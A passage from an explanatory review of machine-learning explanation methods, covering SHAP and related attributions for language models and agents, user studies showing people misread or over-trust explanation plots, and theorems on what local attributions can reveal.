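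SHAP's scores did worse on this test than predicting the average output every time. The test puts SHAP at a disadvantage because SHAP is meant to divide one prediction among the parts of the input, rather than to predict other outputs. The test also hides about half the parts of each input.

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to study a trick question in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and the model must say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences had a negative combined effect with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle, where the trolley is heading towards the people. To test this explanation, a user could change the trolley to a shopping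 cart and the lever to a button. If the model then answers correctly, the explanation is probably right.

### Long reasoning and agents

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one step of reasoning and then an answer. The table shows how much each piece of text depends directly on the text before it.

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Reasoning step |
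|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The first sentence influences the answer more than the second, because the answer depends mostly on the reasoning step, which comes mainly from the first sentence. Adding each sentence's direct influence to its influence through the reasoning step gives 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 for the first and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34 for the second. Direct influence alone would give the second sentence twice the weight of the first.

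Walker and Ewetz's CAGE method does this calculation for all steps of a reply. They tested it on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added, and measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly their fair portion of the credit. CAGE raised this share by an average of 40% over methods that count only direct influence, and by at most 134%. Even that largest increase, from 0.20 to 0.46, left most relevant sentences with too much or too little credit. CAGE also sets negative influences to 0, which hides any sentence that counted against the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the idea of indirect influence to models that reason about images.

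In LIT, a user can follow such a chain by hand. Sequence Salience also colours the model's own earlier text, so the developer in the menu case could click the recommendation, see that it depends on the analysis of the quiche, and then click the analysis. This becomes impractical with hundreds of steps.

Agents, which are models that act through software tools, add more material to trace. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's history into user messages, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories, so that each piece can get a score. But a single ranking may not be enough, because the relevant pieces can depend on which part of an action an auditor asks about. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and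 the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request.

The method therefore takes the auditor's question as an input. It also works without access to the weights of the model that acted, because it computes gradients on small open models that read the agent's history instead. Three such models rank the steps, and another language model chooses among their top candidates when they disagree. On 1,041 questions about agents that used GPT-4.1, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time. The best result from asking a leading language model to read the whole history was 60.4%.

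The system still chose the wrong source in more than a third of cases. Liu and colleagues also note that it traces an action to the visible record, not to the acting model's internal computation. It can identify the policy that justifies a cancellation even if the agent would have cancelled without it. Checking whether the policy affected the decision requires removing it and running the agent again.

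### Tools that show internal features

Input attributions show which parts of a prompt mattered, but not what the model did with them. Butler and colleagues regard finding the important combinations of inputs as a step before studying how the model computes with them.

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, is a tool for that second task. It includes sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers also call these patterns features, although they are not inputs. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

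In the menu case, a salience map could show that the line about eggs influenced the recommendation. An internal tool might show whether the model represented eggs as something the customer must avoid or just as an ingredient. The label on a pattern can be wrong, so researchers test it by suppressing the pattern and checking whether the reply changes as expected. This requires the model's weights, and someone has to train new autoencoders for each model.

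## Data scientists and doctors reading explanations

An explanation can match a model exactly and still mislead someone who misreads it or relies on it too heavily. Some studies of this problem measure whether people understand an explanation, and others measure whether they like or trust it. Fewer measure whether it helps people make better decisions, and their results are the least encouraging.

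### Faults planted in a dataset

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use explanations to find ordinary faults in data. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they run into at work. They then built six of these problems into an exercise and watched 11 data scientists work through it.

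Each participant received a dataset, a model trained on it, plots explaining the model, and a printed tutorial. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five participants had SHAP plots of a model made of many decision trees. The other six had plots of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. A GAM needs no post-hoc explanation because plots of its curves show the model itself. Both models were about 90% accurate.

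| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed as different kinds of work | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded twice, in words and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours divided into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
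| Old data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model using explanations of 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues scored generously, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more tests, as noticing a problem. Participants still noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average. There was little need for a plot to notice the two problems that most people caught, since people could guess that a model from 1994 might be out of date. Participants noticed the four faults in the data 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

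Because so many high earners were falsely listed as 38, the model learned to associate that age with high income, and the plots showed a spike there. One participant with the GAM saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot accurately showed the model's behavior, but the participant mistook that pattern for a fact about people aged 38.

Another participant, who had SHAP plots, ran a statistical test on the ages, found that the result matched the plots, and concluded "All's good!" The test used the same faulty data as the model, so the match was not evidence that the pattern was real.

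Other participants trusted SHAP because of its reputation. One admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason. Two participants, by contrast, largely stopped using their tool. One of them asked, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" after failing to work out the size of each feature's share from a SHAP force plot.

### What people think the plots show

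The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and plots. They asked what the axes of each plot represented. One axis always showed a score, such as the SHAP value. The table combines the answers for both tools.

| Description of the score axis | Plot for one prediction | Plot for one feature | Plot for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
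| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People who defined the SHAP scores incorrectly often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers in the data. In the loan model, the first mistake would mean reading credit history's share of +0.225 as a predicted score of 0.225. Writing a definition is harder than using a plot, so the table may understate what people could do in practice. But someone who mistakes a share for a prediction will draw wrong conclusions from almost any SHAP plot.

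About half of the participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, which suggests that many sensed something wrong. However, they rated the explanations as no less reasonable than the others did, and they were no less willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

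Some participants invented reasons for what they saw, which were plausible but were not evidence about the model. One person with rearranged SHAP plots thought it made sense that the model predicted a high income for a married, college-educated man or woman in full-time work. Another, whose plots were genuine, said that widowed people earn more because they are likely to inherit assets.

Participants who used the GAM read their plots more accurately and with less effort than participants who used SHAP. This favours the GAM and its plots taken together, but the two groups were looking at different models, so the difference may not come from the explanations alone.

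### Labels drawn backwards

Some readers cannot tell which feature a bar in an explanation plot belongs to. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, tested SHAP and LIME plots for classifiers of offensive language in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, all written from right to left. The standard plots drew the letters in the wrong order, as if the English word "not" were labelled "ton". They also failed to join the letters in Urdu, Arabic and Persian, where a letter's shape depends on the letters next to it.

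The attribution scores were correct. The fault was in Matplotlib, the Python library that draws the plots for both methods, so a better way of computing the scores would not have helped.

Zia and Malik measured the damage by having text-recognition software read 200 labels in each language. They calculated the error rate by counting the character corrections needed to recover the original words and dividing by the words' length. The rate was between 0.82 and 0.98, so the software recovered almost nothing. This test did not include human readers, who might decode a reversed Hebrew word, but few people would do that for every bar in a plot.

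A common workaround among programmers reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting. For Urdu, it was slightly worse than doing nothing, with an error rate of 0.998, because modern Urdu fonts lack the special characters it uses. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in mid-2026, fixed the standard plots for Arabic and Persian, but it reverses the text without an error message for anyone who still uses the workaround. Zia and Malik's own software draws the labels correctly in both versions, though the bars still run from left to right.

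### Explanation tools compared with no tool

The 2020 study had no group without explanations, so it could not show whether the plots helped or hurt. Its lead researcher, Harmanpreet Kaur, included such a group in a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 119 machine-learning practitioners a version of the same census data with two of the faults. They divided the practitioners into five groups and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, such as which change would raise a particular person's predicted income above $50,000.

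| Group | Time (minutes) | Correct answers | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM plots | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Interactive dashboard for the GAM | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool with SHAP | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

All four groups with explanations were faster and less accurate. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have given 40%, and the groups with explanations hardly did better.

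Users of the What-If Tool reported the most effort of any group, and some found the screen overwhelming. The researchers had expected interactive tools to make people think harder, but the question about changing the prediction should have been easy for these users because they could test edits.

The researchers think that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and that a plot lets them find one quickly. Wrong answers often matched whatever stood out most in the plot.

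The group without ready-made explanations could still get some by writing their own code or using the optional hints, which included some code and one explanation plot. They used about three hints each, twice as many as the SHAP group. The experiment therefore compares people who received explanations immediately with people who had to make an effort to get them. The hints alone can't explain the gap, though, because the What-If Tool's users took even more hints and did no better than the SHAP group.

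### Asking questions in conversation

People who struggle with plots and menus might do better by asking questions in ordinary language. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets them do this. A user can ask which features mattered most in the prediction for a patient, then ask how the prediction would change if the patient's glucose level were lower. A language model translates each question into a command. The system then runs the command and inserts the result into a sentence template.

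TalkToModel also chooses the attribution method. It runs Kernel SHAP and LIME with four kernel widths, slightly changes the features that each explanation ranks highest, and keeps the explanation whose top features affect the prediction most. This spares users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but it also hides the conflict.

Slack and colleagues compared the system with a popular dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, most with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each person used each interface to answer five questions about a diabetes model. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a given patient's prediction.

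| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per question | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |

If unanswered questions count as wrong, the healthcare workers' score rose from 49% to 79%, a large improvement in finding facts about a model. Nearly half of their errors with the dashboard came from two questions that required several steps, such as choosing the right tab and the right patient. Nobody in the study had to decide whether a patient had diabetes or whether the model was wrong.

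In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people, mostly without a background in machine learning, to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, using 11 facts about each applicant. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their decision. The model was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the prediction, while the others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and the effect of their own edits. They used a dashboard, a chat with fixed options, a similar chat that referred to the user's own reasons, or a free-form conversation with an agent based on GPT-4.

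| Group | Correct final decisions | Accepted the model's correction when they were wrong | Kept their answer when the model was wrong | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Chat with fixed options | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Chat about the user's reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 agent | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

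The third and fourth columns count only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. Good explanations would raise both figures by helping people accept good advice and reject bad advice. These explanations made people more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. Every group would have done better by always following the model.

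The GPT-4 agent produced the most over-reliance. Its users spent almost three times as long as people who saw only the prediction, but they kept a correct answer in only 11% of cases when the model advised otherwise. The features they named as most important also matched SHAP's ranking less closely than those named by the other groups given explanations. A newer language model might explain the scores better, but it might also be more persuasive.

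He and colleagues suggest that exploring explanations made people feel they understood the model better than they did, though they did not measure this directly. Participants who used the dashboard or a chat with fixed options rated the model as easier to understand and predict than the prediction-only group did. People who gave higher ratings for understanding and trust also tended to over-rely on the model. Interaction seems to have increased people's confidence more than it improved their decisions.

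The study can't isolate the effect of editing inputs, since every group with explanations could do it. An edit can show that a higher income would have changed the prediction, but not whether the applicant will repay the loan, so editing may not help with such decisions.

### What doctors say and what they decide

Many medical studies ask doctors for their opinions of explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that a language model had written from SHAP values. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The researchers describe the survey as early feedback rather than clinical validation, and it cannot show whether the reports would help a cardiologist catch a wrong diagnosis.

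Doctors may also like an explanation because it matches what they already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with people who treat heart disease, many participants praised SHAP for matching their clinical experience. One said they would have guessed the top feature, a blood marker of strain on the heart. Another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", though a brief explanation cleared up such confusion. Agreement with medical knowledge offers some reassurance that a model isn't using absurd features, but a model can use sensible features and still be wrong about a patient.

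Presentation also affects what people think of an explanation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time, among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 was rated higher only when it was shown as text and SHAP as a chart, so people may have preferred reading text.

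Measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, because the two can move in opposite directions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy but lower trust. The participating doctors and nurse practitioners gave the system an average trust rating of 4.62 when it showed each feature's contribution, compared with 4.95 for the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. Some of that difference may reflect familiarity with the checklist. Lower trust can also be useful if it makes people check more carefully.

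Explanations can also make clinical decisions worse. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care doctors and laypeople examined skin images with AI assistance. In some situations, adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation appeared to do more harm than good.

Nagendran and Festor (2024) note that few studies test explanations on clinicians, and that even fewer observe doctors' behaviour in lifelike conditions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied how sonographers respond to predictions and explanations, and write that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions is poorly understood. Explanations could be more useful in a hospital than in online loan experiments, because doctors who have the time can follow them up by examining the patient again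 or ordering another test.

### Where explanations helped

The favourable and unfavourable results may differ partly because the tasks differed. TalkToModel helped people answer questions about what a model does, and an accurate explanation contains those answers. The loan participants had to judge when the model was wrong, which an explanation may not show.

An explanation can expose an error if its reader has relevant knowledge that isn't built into the model. The students in the husky study could see the snow in the photographs and knew that it was irrelevant to whether an animal was a husky or a wolf. The loan participants had the same 11 facts as the model and little experience of lending, so they had few grounds for rejecting its advice.

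LIT makes it quick to make edits and run checks across a dataset, but users still have to decide to do so. In the 2020 exercise, counting the high earners listed as 38 would have exposed the fault within a minute, but most of the data scientists did not do it. In the 2024 experiment, the people without ready-made explanations wrote more of their own code, read more of the documentation, and gave the most accurate answers.

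Expertise helps people read explanations, but not reliably. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But one participant with four years of experience noticed no problems in the rearranged plots, while another with two months noticed the suspicious spike in age. *Interpretability Gone Bad* found that experience did not stop people from settling for the first plausible answer. Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning, and few people have both.

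*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface meant to give users a reason to check when explanations disagree. It shows TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME scores side by side, with rules extracted from the same random forest. A weather specialist, for example, can look for places where the explanations conflict and compare them with what is known about the weather. Three specialists found the interface useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in explanation methods had trouble relating the rules to the scores. Their opinions don't show whether the interface would help them catch more errors, but an exercise with planted faults, like the false ages in the census data, could measure that.

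## What theorems say a local explanation can reveal

Even a careful reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct explanation, because very different models can have the same explanation. For an applicant with a steady income (A) and a long credit history (B), SHAP with the all-zero baseline gives the same explanation for the first lender's model, 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.60AB, and a second lender's, 0.10 + 0.50A + 0.30B. If each lender approves every score above 0.35 and the applicant then loses her steady income, the first lender would reject her with a score of 0.10, while the second would approve her with a score of 0.40.

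| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Score now | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of steady income | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of credit history | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score without steady income | 0.10, refused | 0.40, approved |

Many other models would produce the same explanation. If a model uses only these two features, SHAP gives these shares whenever the score is 0.90 with both features, 0.10 with neither, and 0.20 higher with only a steady income than with only a long credit history. If scores run from 0 to 1, the applicant's score without her steady income could be anything from 0 to 0.80.

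A different baseline sometimes helps. Suppose half the baseline population has each feature, independently of the other. The first lender's explanation then fits only models that would give her between 0 and 0.15 without her income, so she could work out that she would be refused. The second lender's explanation fits models that would give her anything from 0 to 0.45, so she could not tell. Having more features makes such inferences harder, because twenty yes/no features describe over a million kinds of applicant, while SHAP returns only 20 shares.

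### Why a share can be no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorems cover attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorems apply to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which have both properties, but not to LIME, which is not complete.

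Imagine a user who wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly, and who sees only the attribution scores. The user may apply any rule to the scores, including one that involves tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by two numbers. Its sensitivity is its chance of answering "rises" for the rising model on which it does worst, and its specificity is its chance of answering "falls" for the falling model on which it does worst. They prove that

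specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A perfect rule would score 1 on both. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "rises" scores 1 and 0, so these two rules reach the limit without using the explanation.

The proof requires a class of possible models rich enough that, for any model in it, the class also includes models that behave the same way near the input but are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this requirement. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood. The two lenders' yes/no models don't meet all of these assumptions, so they only illustrate the theorem.

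A model with income as its only feature illustrates the proof. Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 scores 0.50. Between £25,000 and £35,000, the score rises by 0.01 for every extra £1,000 in one version of the model and falls by 0.01 in another. A programmer can adjust each version outside that range until its average score over the population is 0.40. Income then has a share of 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10 in both versions, although a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score in one and lower it in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any share, a rich class of models contains one with both.

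Raising a feature with a positive share may therefore not raise the output, and the model may still use a feature whose share is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. That conclusion may be correct, but the values alone can't establish it.

### Simple models and trained networks

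The theorem is about the worst models in a class, so it doesn't establish how often a share misleads. Bilodeau and colleagues also study a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution. Take n = 2, an input of x = 1, and a baseline with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The slope at the input is 2a − 1 and the share is 0.4a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. For baselines like this one, the share has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the family, whatever the power n.

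Their experiments used neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed explanations for 20 test cases. They then checked whether the scores could predict if it was better to raise or lower a feature, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. The version of LIME they used sampled close to the input and did not group feature values into bins, so its results may not hold for the LIME software's default settings.

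Part of SHAP's poor result on the direction test comes from how the experiment used the shares. It treated a high share as a reason to raise the feature, which fails even for a linear model. If a higher income raises the model's output, a below-average income still gets a negative share. A user who knew the model was linear could correct for this by accounting for the average. The theorem is more general than the experiment because it covers every way of reading the shares, including rules that also depend on the applicant and the baseline.

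### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to find that out. One run is enough to see what the model predicts if the loan applicant loses her income.

A feature with a continuous range has too many values to try them all. But suppose the output can't change faster than a known rate L. If it changes by ε anywhere in the range, some change must then be visible across a stretch of values about 2ε/L wide. A test that tries n random values from a range of width δ finds the change with probability

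1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, a change of 0.01 in the output and a range of 0.05, five runs find it 92% of the time.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a success rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, though Kernel SHAP used even more in Patel's census experiment, at 60,000 model inputs per explanation. The bigger difficulty is that the user needs to know L, which isn't provided with a black-box model.

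### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an explanation answers a particular question. Günther and colleagues ask whether it reveals anything substantial about the model at all. They start with a set F of models that a person considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction f(x₀) narrows this to

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

and the explanation E(f, x₀) narrows it further to

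F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

Ruling out a few models isn't enough to count as informative. The gradient of a decision tree, for example, is 0 almost everywhere, because the output is constant within each leaf. Someone who learns that it is 0 at x₀ can exclude only the trees that happen to split exactly there. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the complexity of the two sets, using a measure called Rademacher complexity:

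R_n(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

To calculate it, one draws n random inputs xᵢ, gives each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the model in F whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that best match. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with only one model has a complexity of 0, because its matches and mismatches with random labels cancel out on average. An explanation is informative if

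R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict)

The SHAP explanation of the loan applicant is informative by this definition if the possible models use only A and B. It shows that someone with neither feature would score 0.10 and that the scores of the other two kinds of applicant differ by 0.20. Yet she can't learn from it whether she would still get the loan without her income. Günther and colleagues accept that an informative explanation can still be inadequate for its purpose.

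Their main results for SHAP and gradients depend on which models are possible.

| Explanation | Possible models | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | No |
| SHAP | Decision trees up to a fixed depth | Yes, for large enough n |
| Gradient | Linear functions with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| Gradient | All differentiable functions with bounded outputs | No |
| Gradient | Functions with a limit on the slope and on how fast it changes | Yes |
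| Gradient, with a guarantee for the neighbourhood | Functions with a limit on the slope only | Yes |

The result for deep trees applies to interventional SHAP with continuous features, where the shares depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that have at least one value in common with x₀. A tree of unlimited depth can give each random test point a tiny leaf away from all those inputs, so it can match any labels without changing the shares. But a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and if matching the labels uses them all, the tree may be unable to produce the average that the shares require.

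SHAP is also uninformative for generalized additive models whose curves are deep trees, even though each feature's SHAP share is the height of its curve at x₀ above or below the curve's average. The explanation is exact at x₀, but each curve can take almost any shape elsewhere.

Gradients have a similar weakness. Günther and colleagues describe functions that follow a straight line closely but have tiny, steep wiggles, so the gradient at one point depends on the wiggle and reveals nothing about the line. To prevent this, the slope must change slowly as well as be limited, because a very small wiggle can satisfy any limit on the slope alone.

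Günther and colleagues classify LIME as an approximate gradient. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* supports this connection by treating both LIME and gradients as local approximations of the model. But a gradient depends only on an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, so the negative results apply more naturally to LIME with a narrow kernel than to the default version, for which Günther and colleagues prove no separate theorem.

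### Guarantees for a neighbourhood

A developer can make a gradient explanation informative by adding a guarantee that it changes only slowly nearby:

‖E(f, x) − E(f, y)‖ ≤ δ‖x − y‖ for all x and y within distance r of x₀

The developer supplies r and δ with the explanation. If the guarantee is true, a user knows something about the model's behaviour throughout a region.

Local explanations are difficult to check from outside. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who pool many decisions and explanations and look for contradictions among them. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes. A user who can't run enough queries has to trust the developer.

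Counterfactuals also become more informative when they cover a region. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a loan applicant who earned £30,000 would have been approved with £45,000. For a large class of models, Günther and colleagues count this explanation as uninformative because it gives the decision for only one other input. It would be informative if the lender also guaranteed that no smaller change would have been enough. Ordinary software searches for a nearby example but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest.

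The applicant's case shows that the framework is a limited test of usefulness. She wanted to know about one other input, and the counterfactual gave her that information, even though it barely narrows down what the model could be.

### A relevant feature with a share of zero

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors object instead that SHAP can credit the wrong features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for an irrelevant feature and zero for a relevant one, sometimes in the same explanation.

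A set of features is sufficient if keeping their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. The input to explain is the first row, and all four rows are equally common.

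| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. SHAP starts from the average output, 0.75. Fixing feature 1 first raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing it after feature 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, a loss of 0.25. Feature 1's SHAP value is the average of these two changes, which is 0. Fixing feature 2 adds 0.50 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

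The exact zero depends on the chosen output values, but the ranking can be wrong without it. If the third output were 1.6 instead of 1.5, feature 1 would get −0.04 and feature 2 would get 0.26. The problem can also occur without yes/no features or sudden jumps. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous model, with a limit on how fast its output changes, in which the relevant feature gets 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.50.

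The original loan model has a milder version of the fault. For an applicant with a long credit history but no steady income, only income is relevant, yet her credit history gets +0.075 with the population baseline. Income gets the larger share, so the two features are still ranked correctly.

### The corrected scores

Marques-Silva and Huang's early papers presented these examples as a refutation of Shapley values for explanation. The later work places the fault in the game that SHAP uses. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) keep Shapley's rule and replace the expected output with another payout. As SHAP's uniqueness theorem leaves the game open, this change is consistent with it. The new payout is

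v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise

In the two-feature example, any group with feature 1 has a value of 1 and any other group has a value of 0. Feature 1 therefore gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. For numerical outputs, the user can set a tolerance so that a change too small to matter doesn't count as a different prediction.

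However, the corrected scores don't distinguish the two lenders. With a cut-off of 0.35, the first lender approves only applicants who have both a steady income and a long credit history. The second approves anyone who has either. For an applicant with both, each lender's corrected scores are one half for income and one half for credit history. The minimal sufficient sets differ before they are turned into scores, since the first lender has one set with two features and the second has two sets with one feature each.

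### Replies to the counterexamples

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the reply that Shapley values and relevance simply measure different things, because a feature that matters most to a prediction can get a Shapley value of 0. It adds that earlier work justified Shapley values on the grounds that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

The reply seems partly right. In the two-feature example, feature 2 moves the output from −0.5 to 1.5 when feature 1 is 0, and SHAP includes those cases because it compares the input with the whole population. SHAP guarantees a zero share only for features that never change the output, so the example doesn't violate that guarantee. But it does refute the common reading of a share as a measure of how much this prediction depends on the feature.

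The sign of a feature's Shapley value does not always show which way the feature pushes the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. That feature plays no part in fixing the prediction at 0 or in changing it, so the sign of its value does not indicate a direction of influence.

Some defenders of SHAP acknowledge its limitations but point to discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. Létoffé and colleagues, who quote them, reply that popularity can't establish rigour and that the main conclusions of studies based on SHAP need reassessment. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, which defends such methods in general and doesn't respond to these papers, calls the demand for flawless definitions "explainability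 perfectionism". It accepts criticisms of SHAP mostly as guidance for research. That is reasonable for exploring a model when further tests are possible, but it doesn't support a conclusion that rests only on the shares SHAP assigns to features.

Other researchers have proposed alternatives in response to the counterexamples. According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025), one group uses power indices, which political scientists developed to measure a voter's influence. Amoukou and Brunel's examples of models with two regions separately support part of the criticism, since SHAP fails there even with independent features and exact calculation.

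### Ordinary models and prior knowledge

It is less clear how often ordinary models produce such failures. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that they exist for yes/no functions of any number of variables, but leaves their frequency to future research.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those of nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores, for models trained on 11 datasets. Their overlap measure ranges from 0 for rankings with nothing in common to 1 for identical rankings, and gives most weight to the top few features. The average was 0.84 for a small dataset about irises, 0.37 for census data on income, and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the irises. The comparison also can't show which ranking is better unless one already accepts their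 definition of relevance. nuSHAP tested whether a set of features was sufficient only on the inputs that SHAP had sampled, so it could miss exceptions.

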